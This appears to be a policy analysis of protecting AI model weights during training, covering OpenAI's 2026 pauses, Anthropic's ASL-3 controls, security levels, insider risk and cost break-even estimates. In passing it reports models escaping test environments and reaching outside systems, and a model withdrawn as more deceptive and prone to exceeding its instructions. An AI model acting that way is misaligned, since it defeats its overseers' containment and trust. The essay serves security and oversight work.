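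Some of this work also helped outsiders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the tests uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in much web software, and that corrected versions were then released. The repairs to OpenAI's own systems are harder to judge. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in those systems in a separate review. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

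OpenAI's decision in late September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate matter. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. OpenAI said the September pause did not cover the model. The company would probably have held Astra back no matter how well it had protected the weights.

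OpenAI cancelled the product but hopes to do further reinforcement learning on the same base model. The base checkpoint therefore remains valuable, and OpenAI has reason to keep guarding it.

### Which measures protected the weights?

Most of the interruptions came from incidents in which models escaped their test or training environments. The 7 August decision is the only one that OpenAI linked directly to both Astra's capability and stronger weight protection.

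| Interruption | Reason OpenAI gave | Main purpose of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to some model use in research clusters, from July | The Hugging Face incident | Containment |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning, reported on 18 August | The Hugging Face incident | Containment, monitoring and alignment |
| Hold on the largest run, until 28 August | A higher standard for training future versions of Astra | Containment and alignment |
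| Pause in Astra work that fell short of the new controls, from 7 August | Possible Critical ability | Containment, monitoring and weight security |
| Pause in training and tool use, 20 September to 1 October | An agent's access to the internet | Containment |

The July incident and Astra's rating are easy to confuse as causes because OpenAI discussed them together on 18 August. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) attributes the two-week pause to that attack, as OpenAI did on 1 September. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) lists the halted Astra workloads separately from the pause.

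Some of the containment measures, such as the network restrictions, make theft harder as well. OpenAI also reduced standing privileges (access that stays open when nobody needs it), which limits what an intruder can do with a stolen account.

Theft received less attention as the release approached. In a September post, OpenAI listed two ways a model as capable as Astra could cause severe harm during development and after release: malicious people could use it, or it could take unauthorised actions itself. Someone who stole the weights would be one of those malicious people, but the safeguards OpenAI described against them were refusals, classifiers and the detection of abusive accounts, none of which protects the weights. OpenAI did not say in the post whether the stronger weight protection and encryption it had promised in August were complete.

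### What protected Astra's checkpoints before 7 August?

OpenAI has not disclosed which controls protected Astra's earlier checkpoints. They probably had some protection, since the company's Frontier Governance Framework, in force since May, covers all unreleased weights, and the word "enhanced" in the August announcement implies that some controls already existed. If OpenAI was treating Astra as High during training, the controls for that level should also have applied, but it has not published when it began treating the model as High.

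The question matters because the announcement came about four weeks before release, when most of Astra's checkpoints must already have existed. In the hypothetical run used earlier, with release on day 240 and a model that is dangerous to lose from day 96, the announcement would fall around day 212. A developer that waited until then to strengthen its security would have left dangerous checkpoints under weaker protection for about 116 days.

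A developer can still extend stronger protection to the older files if it finds all of them. A storage system that can process 100 GB a second would take about 39 hours to re-encrypt a thousand full checkpoints of 14 TB each (14,000 TB in total). Finding stray copies and changing every program and account that reads the files would probably take much longer. OpenAI has not said whether it encrypted, moved or deleted its older copies of Astra.

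OpenAI did not say which RAND level Astra's checkpoints met before and after the August measures, so outsiders cannot tell whether the measures closed a serious gap or added a little to protection that was already strong. Developers have a good reason to keep some details of their security private, because a description of the controls could help an attacker, but OpenAI could have named the levels without revealing how it met them.

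### Anthropic's stronger security for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 standards on 22 May 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4. It did so because it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed this threshold, and it described the step as precautionary and provisional. OpenAI gave much the same reason for its decision on Astra, where the concern was cyberattacks.

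Weight security was a much larger part of Anthropic's change. The company described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. Access to the weights needed approval from two people, and staff computers could run only approved software. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. The time a thief needs under such a limit is:

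time = size of the copy / permitted rate

A 0.5 TB compressed copy would take nearly six days to transfer out at 1 MB a second, and 58 days at a tenth of that rate. The limit is useful only if the security team notices the transfer before it finishes. Anthropic did not publish its rate, but it expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very hard for a thief to finish before anyone noticed.

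Anthropic announced no pause, probably in part because it had published its list of planned controls seven months earlier and already had many of them in place. Another, less flattering explanation is that it had excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard only about a week before the activation. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that the company had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute in order to meet it.

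Greenblatt was mainly concerned about how many people the exclusion might cover. Anthropic counted employees as sophisticated insiders if they had access to systems that process model weights, which he pointed out could include much of the technical staff. Anthropic treated the change as minor, and it may have made little difference in practice, since controls such as two-person approval hinder insiders anyway. But its timing makes this a weaker example of a developer meeting a standard it had set in advance.

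Anthropic activated the standard at launch, so the announcement also provides little information about how well the company had protected the model's earlier checkpoints. Some of the controls were in place during training, but Anthropic did not publish a date for each one.

Anthropic did pause some training in 2026, for reasons closer to those behind OpenAI's pauses. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The UA.News summary of its stock market filing mentions a halt of more than a month in training one model, which may be the same pause. These measures followed the tests in which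 Anthropic's models had reached outside systems, so they are evidence of how much containment disrupts development, more than of how much protecting weights does.

### What did the changes cost?

The companies published durations for some pauses and only one estimate of a continuing expense. OpenAI put the computing needed for its expanded monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the inference being monitored, with large differences between workloads. Inference here means running the model to produce output. The figure is therefore not a 20 per cent increase in the cost of developing a model, because pretraining involves little inference of this kind. The increase for any stage is:

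extra cost = 0.2 × share of computing spent on monitored inference

Reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference, because the model has to attempt tasks before it can learn from the results. If inference takes up half the computing in that stage, monitoring adds 10 per cent to the stage's total. For a model that costs $100 million to pretrain and $25 million to $39 million to train with reinforcement learning, monitoring would add $2.5 million to $3.9 million, or between 2 and 3 per cent of the combined cost. If the developer added no chips, a 60-day stage would take about six days longer. Monitoring also takes staff time, since OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

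The cost of a pause is hard to estimate from its length alone, because the developer may find other work for the chips. Suppose a run uses 50,000 chips at $4 an hour each. Leaving them all idle for two weeks would cost about $67 million, but the loss would be about $13 million if the developer found equally useful work for four-fifths of them. OpenAI continued smaller runs and tests during the August pause but has not published how many chips stood idle.

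The effect on progress is uncertain for the same reason. The two-week pause and the September pause together lasted 25 days. Scores on Epoch AI's index have recently risen by 14 points a year, so stopping all progress for that long would have lost about one point, compared with a gap of 8 points between the best closed and open models. This estimate probably overstates the effect of the two pauses, because other research continued, but it leaves out workloads that stayed stopped for longer. A lost month could also matter more against another closed developer, whose models may be only slightly behind.

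OpenAI has asserted the other costs without giving figures. It wrote in August of great cost and delays, and acknowledged in November that its new requirements slow releases. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes an essay in which the company says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI was arguing for shared standards that would place similar burdens on its rivals, so it had an interest in presenting the cost as high. The claim is still plausible, since several weeks of restricted training must have displaced some useful work.

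Nobody has published a figure for how much weight security alone cost or slowed development. OpenAI did not give the cost of its stronger encryption, and Anthropic did not report how much its two-person approvals or limits on outgoing data slowed its researchers. Much of the disruption at OpenAI would have happened even if Astra's weights had been secure from the first checkpoint, because the company would still have had to stop its models from breaking into other organisations' systems.

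OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the July incident. Its monitoring had covered internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, but not every training run and test in which models used tools. Extending existing safeguards to research earlier would have taken computing and engineering time, but it might have prevented the two-week pause.

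For the controls that Astra's rating did require, acting late mainly meant that OpenAI also had to move halted workloads. It would have had to build the isolated environments and strengthen the encryption anyway. If it had done so before the run, researchers could have started in the new environments. But they would also have worked under the stricter controls for months longer, and the companies have not published how much those controls slow ordinary research.

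## Should the strongest security apply before a run's capabilities are known?

OpenAI strengthened Astra's security when most of the model's checkpoints probably already existed. It could have applied the stronger security from the start of the run, but it might then have paid for protection the model didn't need. Developers can choose from four broad policies, which differ in when the strongest controls start and which copies they cover.

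A developer can secure a run from the first checkpoint at the level it expects the finished model to need. METR's template for less advanced developers comes close to this, since it requires the security that matches a threshold to be in place before a model reaches it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for American regulation, would require a regulator to verify the developer's security before training could begin.

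A developer can also start with ordinary protection and upgrade it when its tests cannot rule out danger, as OpenAI did with Astra. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy worked similarly.

Another option is to set a security level for each kind of checkpoint, so that a nearly finished model gets more protection than a copy from the first week of training. Google DeepMind's view that post-trained weights are the most likely target supports this. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposes something similar for whole models, with developers giving up more convenience for security the more sensitive a model is.

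Finally, a developer can reserve full security for the version it is about to release. Hardly anyone defends this policy in principle, though Amazon's and xAI's frameworks come close to it in practice. It is the cheapest policy but the hardest to justify, because a thief would have no reason to wait for the release version when an earlier copy was easier to steal. In the hypothetical run used so far, where theft of the model becomes dangerous on day 96, dangerous copies would have weaker protection for 144 days.

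People also disagree about which level a dangerous model needs. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety practices, found that Google DeepMind's framework recommended levels from about SL2 to SL4, with SL4 for models that do AI research with almost no human involvement. METR's template requires SL5 for such models. Sella Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, criticises Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could help cause mass casualties, because SL2 does not stop crime syndicates or insiders. Two developers could therefore both secure a run from the first day but protect it very differently.

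### The case for starting early

A developer that applies the strongest security from the start of a run can relax it at any time, and if the model proves harmless, it has lost some money and time. If the developer waits and someone steals a dangerous copy, improving security afterwards won't undo the theft.

One reply is that a stolen checkpoint a few months ahead of open-weight models loses its advantage once they match it. But those few months may be enough for a thief to carry out a series of cyberattacks, or for a rival developer to use the checkpoint in building its next model.

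A developer that raises its security halfway through a run is also relying on nobody having broken in already. RAND cites Heartbleed, a flaw in software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, which attackers reportedly exploited for months before it became public in 2014. Brundage points out that intruders have penetrated American infrastructure so thoroughly that it will reportedly take years just to understand the damage. An intruder in a training cluster could copy the weights before the new controls start, or stay hidden after they do. Moving the run to new machines with new accounts would remove some intruders, but not an employee who works for a foreign government.

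Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, assumes that about 0.5 per cent of staff with privileged access at the leading American developer are leaking secrets to a foreign power. Dean bases this loosely on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. If each of n people has that chance independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one spy = 1 − 0.995ⁿ

If each person with access has a 0.5 per cent chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy is about 10 per cent among 20 people, 39 per cent among 100 and 99 per cent among 1,000. Dean assumes that around 1,000 employees could work with the weights at leading developers in late 2024. The 0.5 per cent is little more than a guess, but the calculation shows why the timing of access limits matters. If a developer cuts access from 1,000 people to 20 on day 96, a spy among the 980 who lose access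 may already have a copy.

Early protection also guards against sabotage. A fault planted in a checkpoint too weak to be worth stealing can survive into the finished model. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 essay by a member of Apollo Research, argues that sabotage would be much easier than theft once a developer has reasonable security. Caps on outgoing data do not prevent sabotage, because an attacker can hide something harmful in the large amounts of incoming data that training needs.

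The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would hold all outside data in a separate area for screening, but it acknowledges that no current method reliably detects data poisoning. Applying the strongest security early would therefore protect a run better against file tampering than against poisoned data.

### Building the capacity without switching it on

The strongest facilities, chips and vetting programmes take years to prepare, so developers have good reason to start now. They do not have to use these measures for every run as soon as they are ready. Nevo recommends creating "optionality", the ability to raise security quickly if a model turns out to need it. Building this ability would not in itself slow research.

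The task force that Thiergart co-leads wants developers to be able to switch on SL5 within three to six months, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. But Dean forecasts that getting from SL3 to SL5 for weights would take about 12 months, even with top-priority help from the government. Security professionals in anonymous workshop polls that Dean reports also tended to expect SL5 to take more than six months.

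These estimates describe somewhat different tasks, since the task force assumes most of the preparation is complete. To have SL5 in place by day 96, a developer that needs three months would have to decide by about day 5 of the run, while one that needs 12 months would have to decide about nine months before training began.

Some parts of SL5 are hard to add partway through a run. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires large transfers between enclaves to be made on encrypted physical media, which they warn could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. A developer that had already spread a run over three data centres might have to stop or redesign it.

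Staff also need time to adapt. The Apollo researcher expects that if a security team built an SL5 system and told everyone to start using it, the system would collapse under requests for exceptions. Regular practice could reduce this problem, for example if a developer did one smaller project a year under the full controls to find out which controls stop people from working.

Nevo's plan includes small, highly secure sites that could run models but not pretrain them. These sites could house a model discovered to be critical only after training, but they would do nothing about any copies stolen during training.

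Preparing stronger security in advance makes it less risky to wait for test results before applying it, but only if the developer can switch it on faster than the model becomes dangerous. A developer can reasonably wait for a warning before applying controls that take days, such as shorter access lists, but controls that depend on the building or the chips have to be in place when the run starts.

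### Approval before training

*Certified Safe* proposes giving a regulator part of the decision. Any developer planning a run above a high compute threshold would need a Training Authorization from the regulator, covering the details of the model, a timetable, estimates of how its abilities will progress, and verified safety and security measures. The regulator would monitor training and agree with the developer on the evidence needed for release. After training, the developer would carry out the agreed experiments and could deploy the model if it met the requirements.

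The proposal follows the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying new types of aircraft. The analogy works better for deployment than for training, because an aircraft regulator can test a prototype, but nobody can test a model before it exists. An AI regulator could, however, inspect the developer's security before the first checkpoint. It could look for unencrypted storage, count the people with access and hire a team to try to break in. Approval before training is therefore more practical for weight security than for the model's behaviour.

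A compute threshold would cover some harmless models. *Certified Safe* lists this among the main difficulties, along with the cost of regulation and the risk that developers would use models internally without approval. The paper recommends estimating checkpoints' abilities during training to learn how predictable progress is. If the estimates proved reliable, a regulator could let low-risk runs continue with lighter controls.

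The Future of Life Institute (2023) also proposed separate requirements for training and deployment. If a model could cause only minor harm, its developer would have to register with a national authority to train it and undergo a safety audit by national authorities to deploy it. The heavier requirement applies to deployment, which makes sense for preventing misuse by customers, but the developer would face little outside scrutiny during the months of training, when it is producing checkpoints that could be stolen.

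### What strong security costs

No published estimate gives the cost of SL3, SL4 and SL5 in money and research time. The RAND report has no prices, but it says that cost and effort rise significantly from level to level. Gekker and colleagues also write that each added layer of protection becomes much more expensive, while much of the benefit goes to society rather than the company.

The closest available figure for the cost of the strongest security is Nevo's estimate that full-scale SL5 data centres would need tens of billions of dollars. This covers building entire sites, including much that a developer would have to pay for anyway. Suppose a site costs $30 billion, of which $3 billion is for security. Spread over 20 large runs, the security would cost $150 million per run, or $600 million if there were only five.

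Some of the parts also need research before anyone can build them. A summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development. Security engineers could do much of this work while training continues, so it need not delay AI research by five years.

The effect on research speed may matter more to developers than the direct cost. According to the Apollo researcher, strong security would slow researchers down because they would wait for approval to run experiments, see fewer results from other teams and have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with. They might also be unable to export large amounts of data from an experiment, in case it revealed too much about the weights. SL5, as Thiergart and colleagues describe it, would ban interactive coding inside the enclaves, so researchers could not change a line of code and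 immediately try it on a protected model.

If a two-hour experiment needs another four hours for approval, a researcher who must see each result before planning the next experiment can run only a third as many. A researcher who can prepare several at once is slowed much less. The draft also allows faster work by letting code that has not had full human review run in confined environments outside the enclaves.

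Strict controls might slow safety research the most. Much of it involves trying different training methods on the newest model, looking inside it or searching for ways around its monitoring, all of which need broad access. This is the best argument against putting every checkpoint under the strictest controls, since security against thieves could leave a developer knowing less about its own model. The Apollo researcher considers the slowdown a minor burden for anyone building technology that could cause extreme harm. Developers could reduce the slowdown by giving safety teams priority for approvals and machines, as OpenAI did when it moved work to its new environments in August.

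Brundage uses a 50 per cent slowdown as a hypothetical example of what no company could accept. A company slowed that much would lose six months of progress over a year, while he put the lead over the closest competitor at no more than a few months in early 2025. With a 10 per cent slowdown, it would lose just over one month. He thinks most individual measures would slow a company by far less than 50 per cent, but that adopting all of them at once would be very disruptive.

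Limiting the number of people with access to the weights has drawbacks too, but Brundage notes that almost all work with a model can go through an interface that does not expose them. If the interface is good enough, a developer can remove direct access from hundreds of people without stopping their research. He also argues that companies and governments could share the cost of designing such interfaces.

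Requiring government security clearances for everyone would be much harder, because many essential researchers at American developers are not US citizens. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether the private vetting in their draft could stop a determined state.

### Would it stop the thieves who matter?

Some of RAND's experts thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, while others thought that even the SL3 controls would be enough against every attacker. Because the experts disagree so widely, a developer cannot be confident that moving from SL4 to SL5 adds much protection.

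But theft by the most capable states is only part of the threat. RAND estimates that leading state-backed groups can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, with budgets of up to $10 million each. Only a handful of operations a year get the resources SL5 has to resist, which can reach $1 billion. A developer that stopped everything below that level would force a state to make the theft one of its few top priorities.

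The Apollo researcher adds that a leading state that stole a dangerous model would probably not want it to reach terrorists, and might guard its copy fairly well. On this view, security that only the strongest attackers can beat still prevents a good deal of harm. The argument is weaker if the state itself intends to use the model for an attack.

High security has also worked elsewhere. Brundage cites nuclear weapons and the private keys behind secure websites, some of which would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. The keys are the closer comparison because people depend on them every day without direct access to them. But keys are tiny and rarely change, while a training run constantly rewrites terabytes of weights, so the example shows only that strong protection can be compatible with wide use.

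Open-weight models weaken the argument for protecting an early checkpoint, but only until the checkpoint overtakes them partway through pretraining. A developer that delays strong security for this reason has to keep comparing the checkpoint with open-weight models, because the checkpoint improves every day. It also has to secure the run before the checkpoint overtakes them, which may not leave enough time to build the security.

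Thieves can also steal the methods behind AI progress, which a later RAND report describes as much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A rival that learns these methods could train a similar model without stealing a checkpoint, but it would still need the money and a large computing cluster for the training run. Weight security is therefore most useful against attackers who lack computing power, and it only delays those who have plenty.

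### An illustrative break-even

A rough calculation can show how these arguments trade off. Let R be the cost of a run, c the extra cost of early security as a share of R, q the chance that the model will cross a danger threshold, and d the reduction in the chance of theft. L is the average harm to everyone if someone steals a model that has crossed the threshold. Early security pays when:

L > cR / (q × d)

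Suppose the run costs $1 billion and early security adds 15 per cent, including the cost of slower research. The model has a 30 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, and early security cuts the chance of theft from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Then:

L > $150 million / (0.30 × 0.04) = $12.5 billion

All of these inputs are invented for illustration. Changing one at a time gives:

| Change | Early security pays if theft would cost more than |
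|---|---|
| None | $12.5 billion |
| Overhead of 5% | $4.2 billion |
| Overhead of 60%, as when five runs share the $3 billion | $50 billion |
| 10% chance of crossing the threshold | $37.5 billion |
| 90% chance of crossing the threshold | $4.2 billion |
| Chance of theft falls from 20% to 10% | $5 billion |
| Chance of theft falls from 5% to 4% | $50 billion |

L is an average over all thefts, including those that lead to no serious harm. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. If one theft in ten led to a $200 billion disaster, L would be $20 billion, and early security would be worth its cost in the original example. If one in 50 did, L would be $4 billion, and early security would cost more than it saved.

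The developer has a financial reason to choose less protection. Suppose that a theft would cost the company $2 billion in lost business, whether or not the model was dangerous. Early security would save it an average of $80 million (4 per cent of $2 billion), which is less than the $150 million it costs. If the government paid half, the developer would come out $5 million ahead. Nevo wants public money for security for this kind of reason, as do Gekker and colleagues.

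The staged policy, under which the developer upgrades security when its tests cannot rule out danger, costs less but gives less protection. Suppose that 100 such runs lead to 40 upgrades, covering 27 of the 30 dangerous models and 13 of the 70 harmless ones. Each upgrade costs $75 million for stronger security over the second half of development and $50 million for pausing and moving work, or $125 million in total. Averaged over all 100 runs, that is $50 million per run. Assume that an upgrade cuts the chance of theft by two percentage points instead of four, because thieves have already had half the development period to act.

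With these numbers, the staged policy is worth its cost once L passes $50 million / (0.27 × 0.02), or about $9.3 billion. Securing the whole run costs another $100 million and becomes the better choice when L is above about $15 billion. If upgrades cut the chance of theft by three percentage points, the staged policy is best from about $6 billion to $26 billion. If an upgrade isn't finished before the model is released, the developer pays for it without protecting any pre-release copies.

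This comparison depends heavily on the chance of crossing the threshold. If it is 90 per cent and the tests make errors at about the same rates, the staged policy is never the best choice, because it pays only above about $6.4 billion, while early security pays above $4.2 billion. A developer whose last model crossed the threshold is probably in this position when it trains a larger successor. It does not know exactly what the new model will be able to do, but it has little reason to expect it to be harmless. The case for waiting is stronger for a developer well behind the frontier, or for an experimental run much smaller than the last one.

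This calculation also leaves out the risks that strict controls impede safety research and that a delay lets a less careful developer take the lead. Both would raise the break-even point, while protection against sabotage would lower it.

### Fewer copies, and which old ones to keep

Some measures are cheap enough to use from the first day under any of the four policies. The most basic is to keep fewer copies of the weights. RAND treats gathering the weights into a small number of monitored systems as a prerequisite for many other controls. If each store has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 4.9 per cent with ten stores and 1 per cent with two. That is nearly the same reduction as in the example above, without a special data centre. The real benefit would be smaller, because stores often share software and administrators, and a determined attacker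 would target the remaining ones.

Encrypting stored checkpoints is also fairly cheap, though the developer must keep the keys away from the files. Ordinary encryption does not protect weights while a chip is using them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights in use, but it was not ready for production in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues still see gaps in 2026. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the host computer's processor to isolate their memory, and commercial confidential computing is not designed to resist physical attacks.

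A developer can restrict access to helpful-only models without slowing most researchers, because few people need them. It can also delete each one when the tests end, since making another from a retained checkpoint takes little compute compared with the original run.

Deleting old checkpoints further reduces what a thief could steal, and removes the series of neighbouring checkpoints that a thief could average into a better model. If a developer has encrypted each checkpoint with its own key, destroying that key makes every encrypted copy of the checkpoint unreadable, including backups the developer has lost track of. Copies that someone has already decrypted remain readable.

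The main drawback of deleting checkpoints is that it destroys evidence about how the developer trained the model. Investigators who want to know when a harmful behaviour began have to test copies from before and after it appeared, then look at the training data used in between. Some behaviour might also be visible only partway through training. Investigators could not answer new questions about that period with only a final checkpoint and old test results.

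A developer can keep much of this evidence without keeping every file. Suppose it keeps 64 evenly spaced copies from a 120-day run. If a behaviour stays visible once it appears, investigators can test the middle copy, rule out the half of the run that cannot contain the change, and repeat. Six tests would narrow the change to just under two days. With eight copies, they would need only three tests but could narrow it only to 15 days. If the behaviour might appear and then disappear, they would have to test every copy, and could still miss a behaviour that came and went between two copies.

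For a model with one trillion parameters, 64 copies of the 16-bit weights would take up 128 TB, less than 1% of the space needed for a thousand full checkpoints. Leaving out the optimizer data also makes the archive less useful to a thief who wants to resume pretraining. Investigators may need that data to rerun part of the training, so the developer could keep it for a few important points, such as the start of each stage.

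The archive should be offline, with each key split between several people so that nobody can open it alone. No researcher needs it for daily work, so strong protection is much less of a burden here than on the training cluster. The developer should also set the deletion schedule before the run starts and suspend it after any serious incident. Otherwise, the developer could delete the copies that would show what went wrong and describe this as a security measure.
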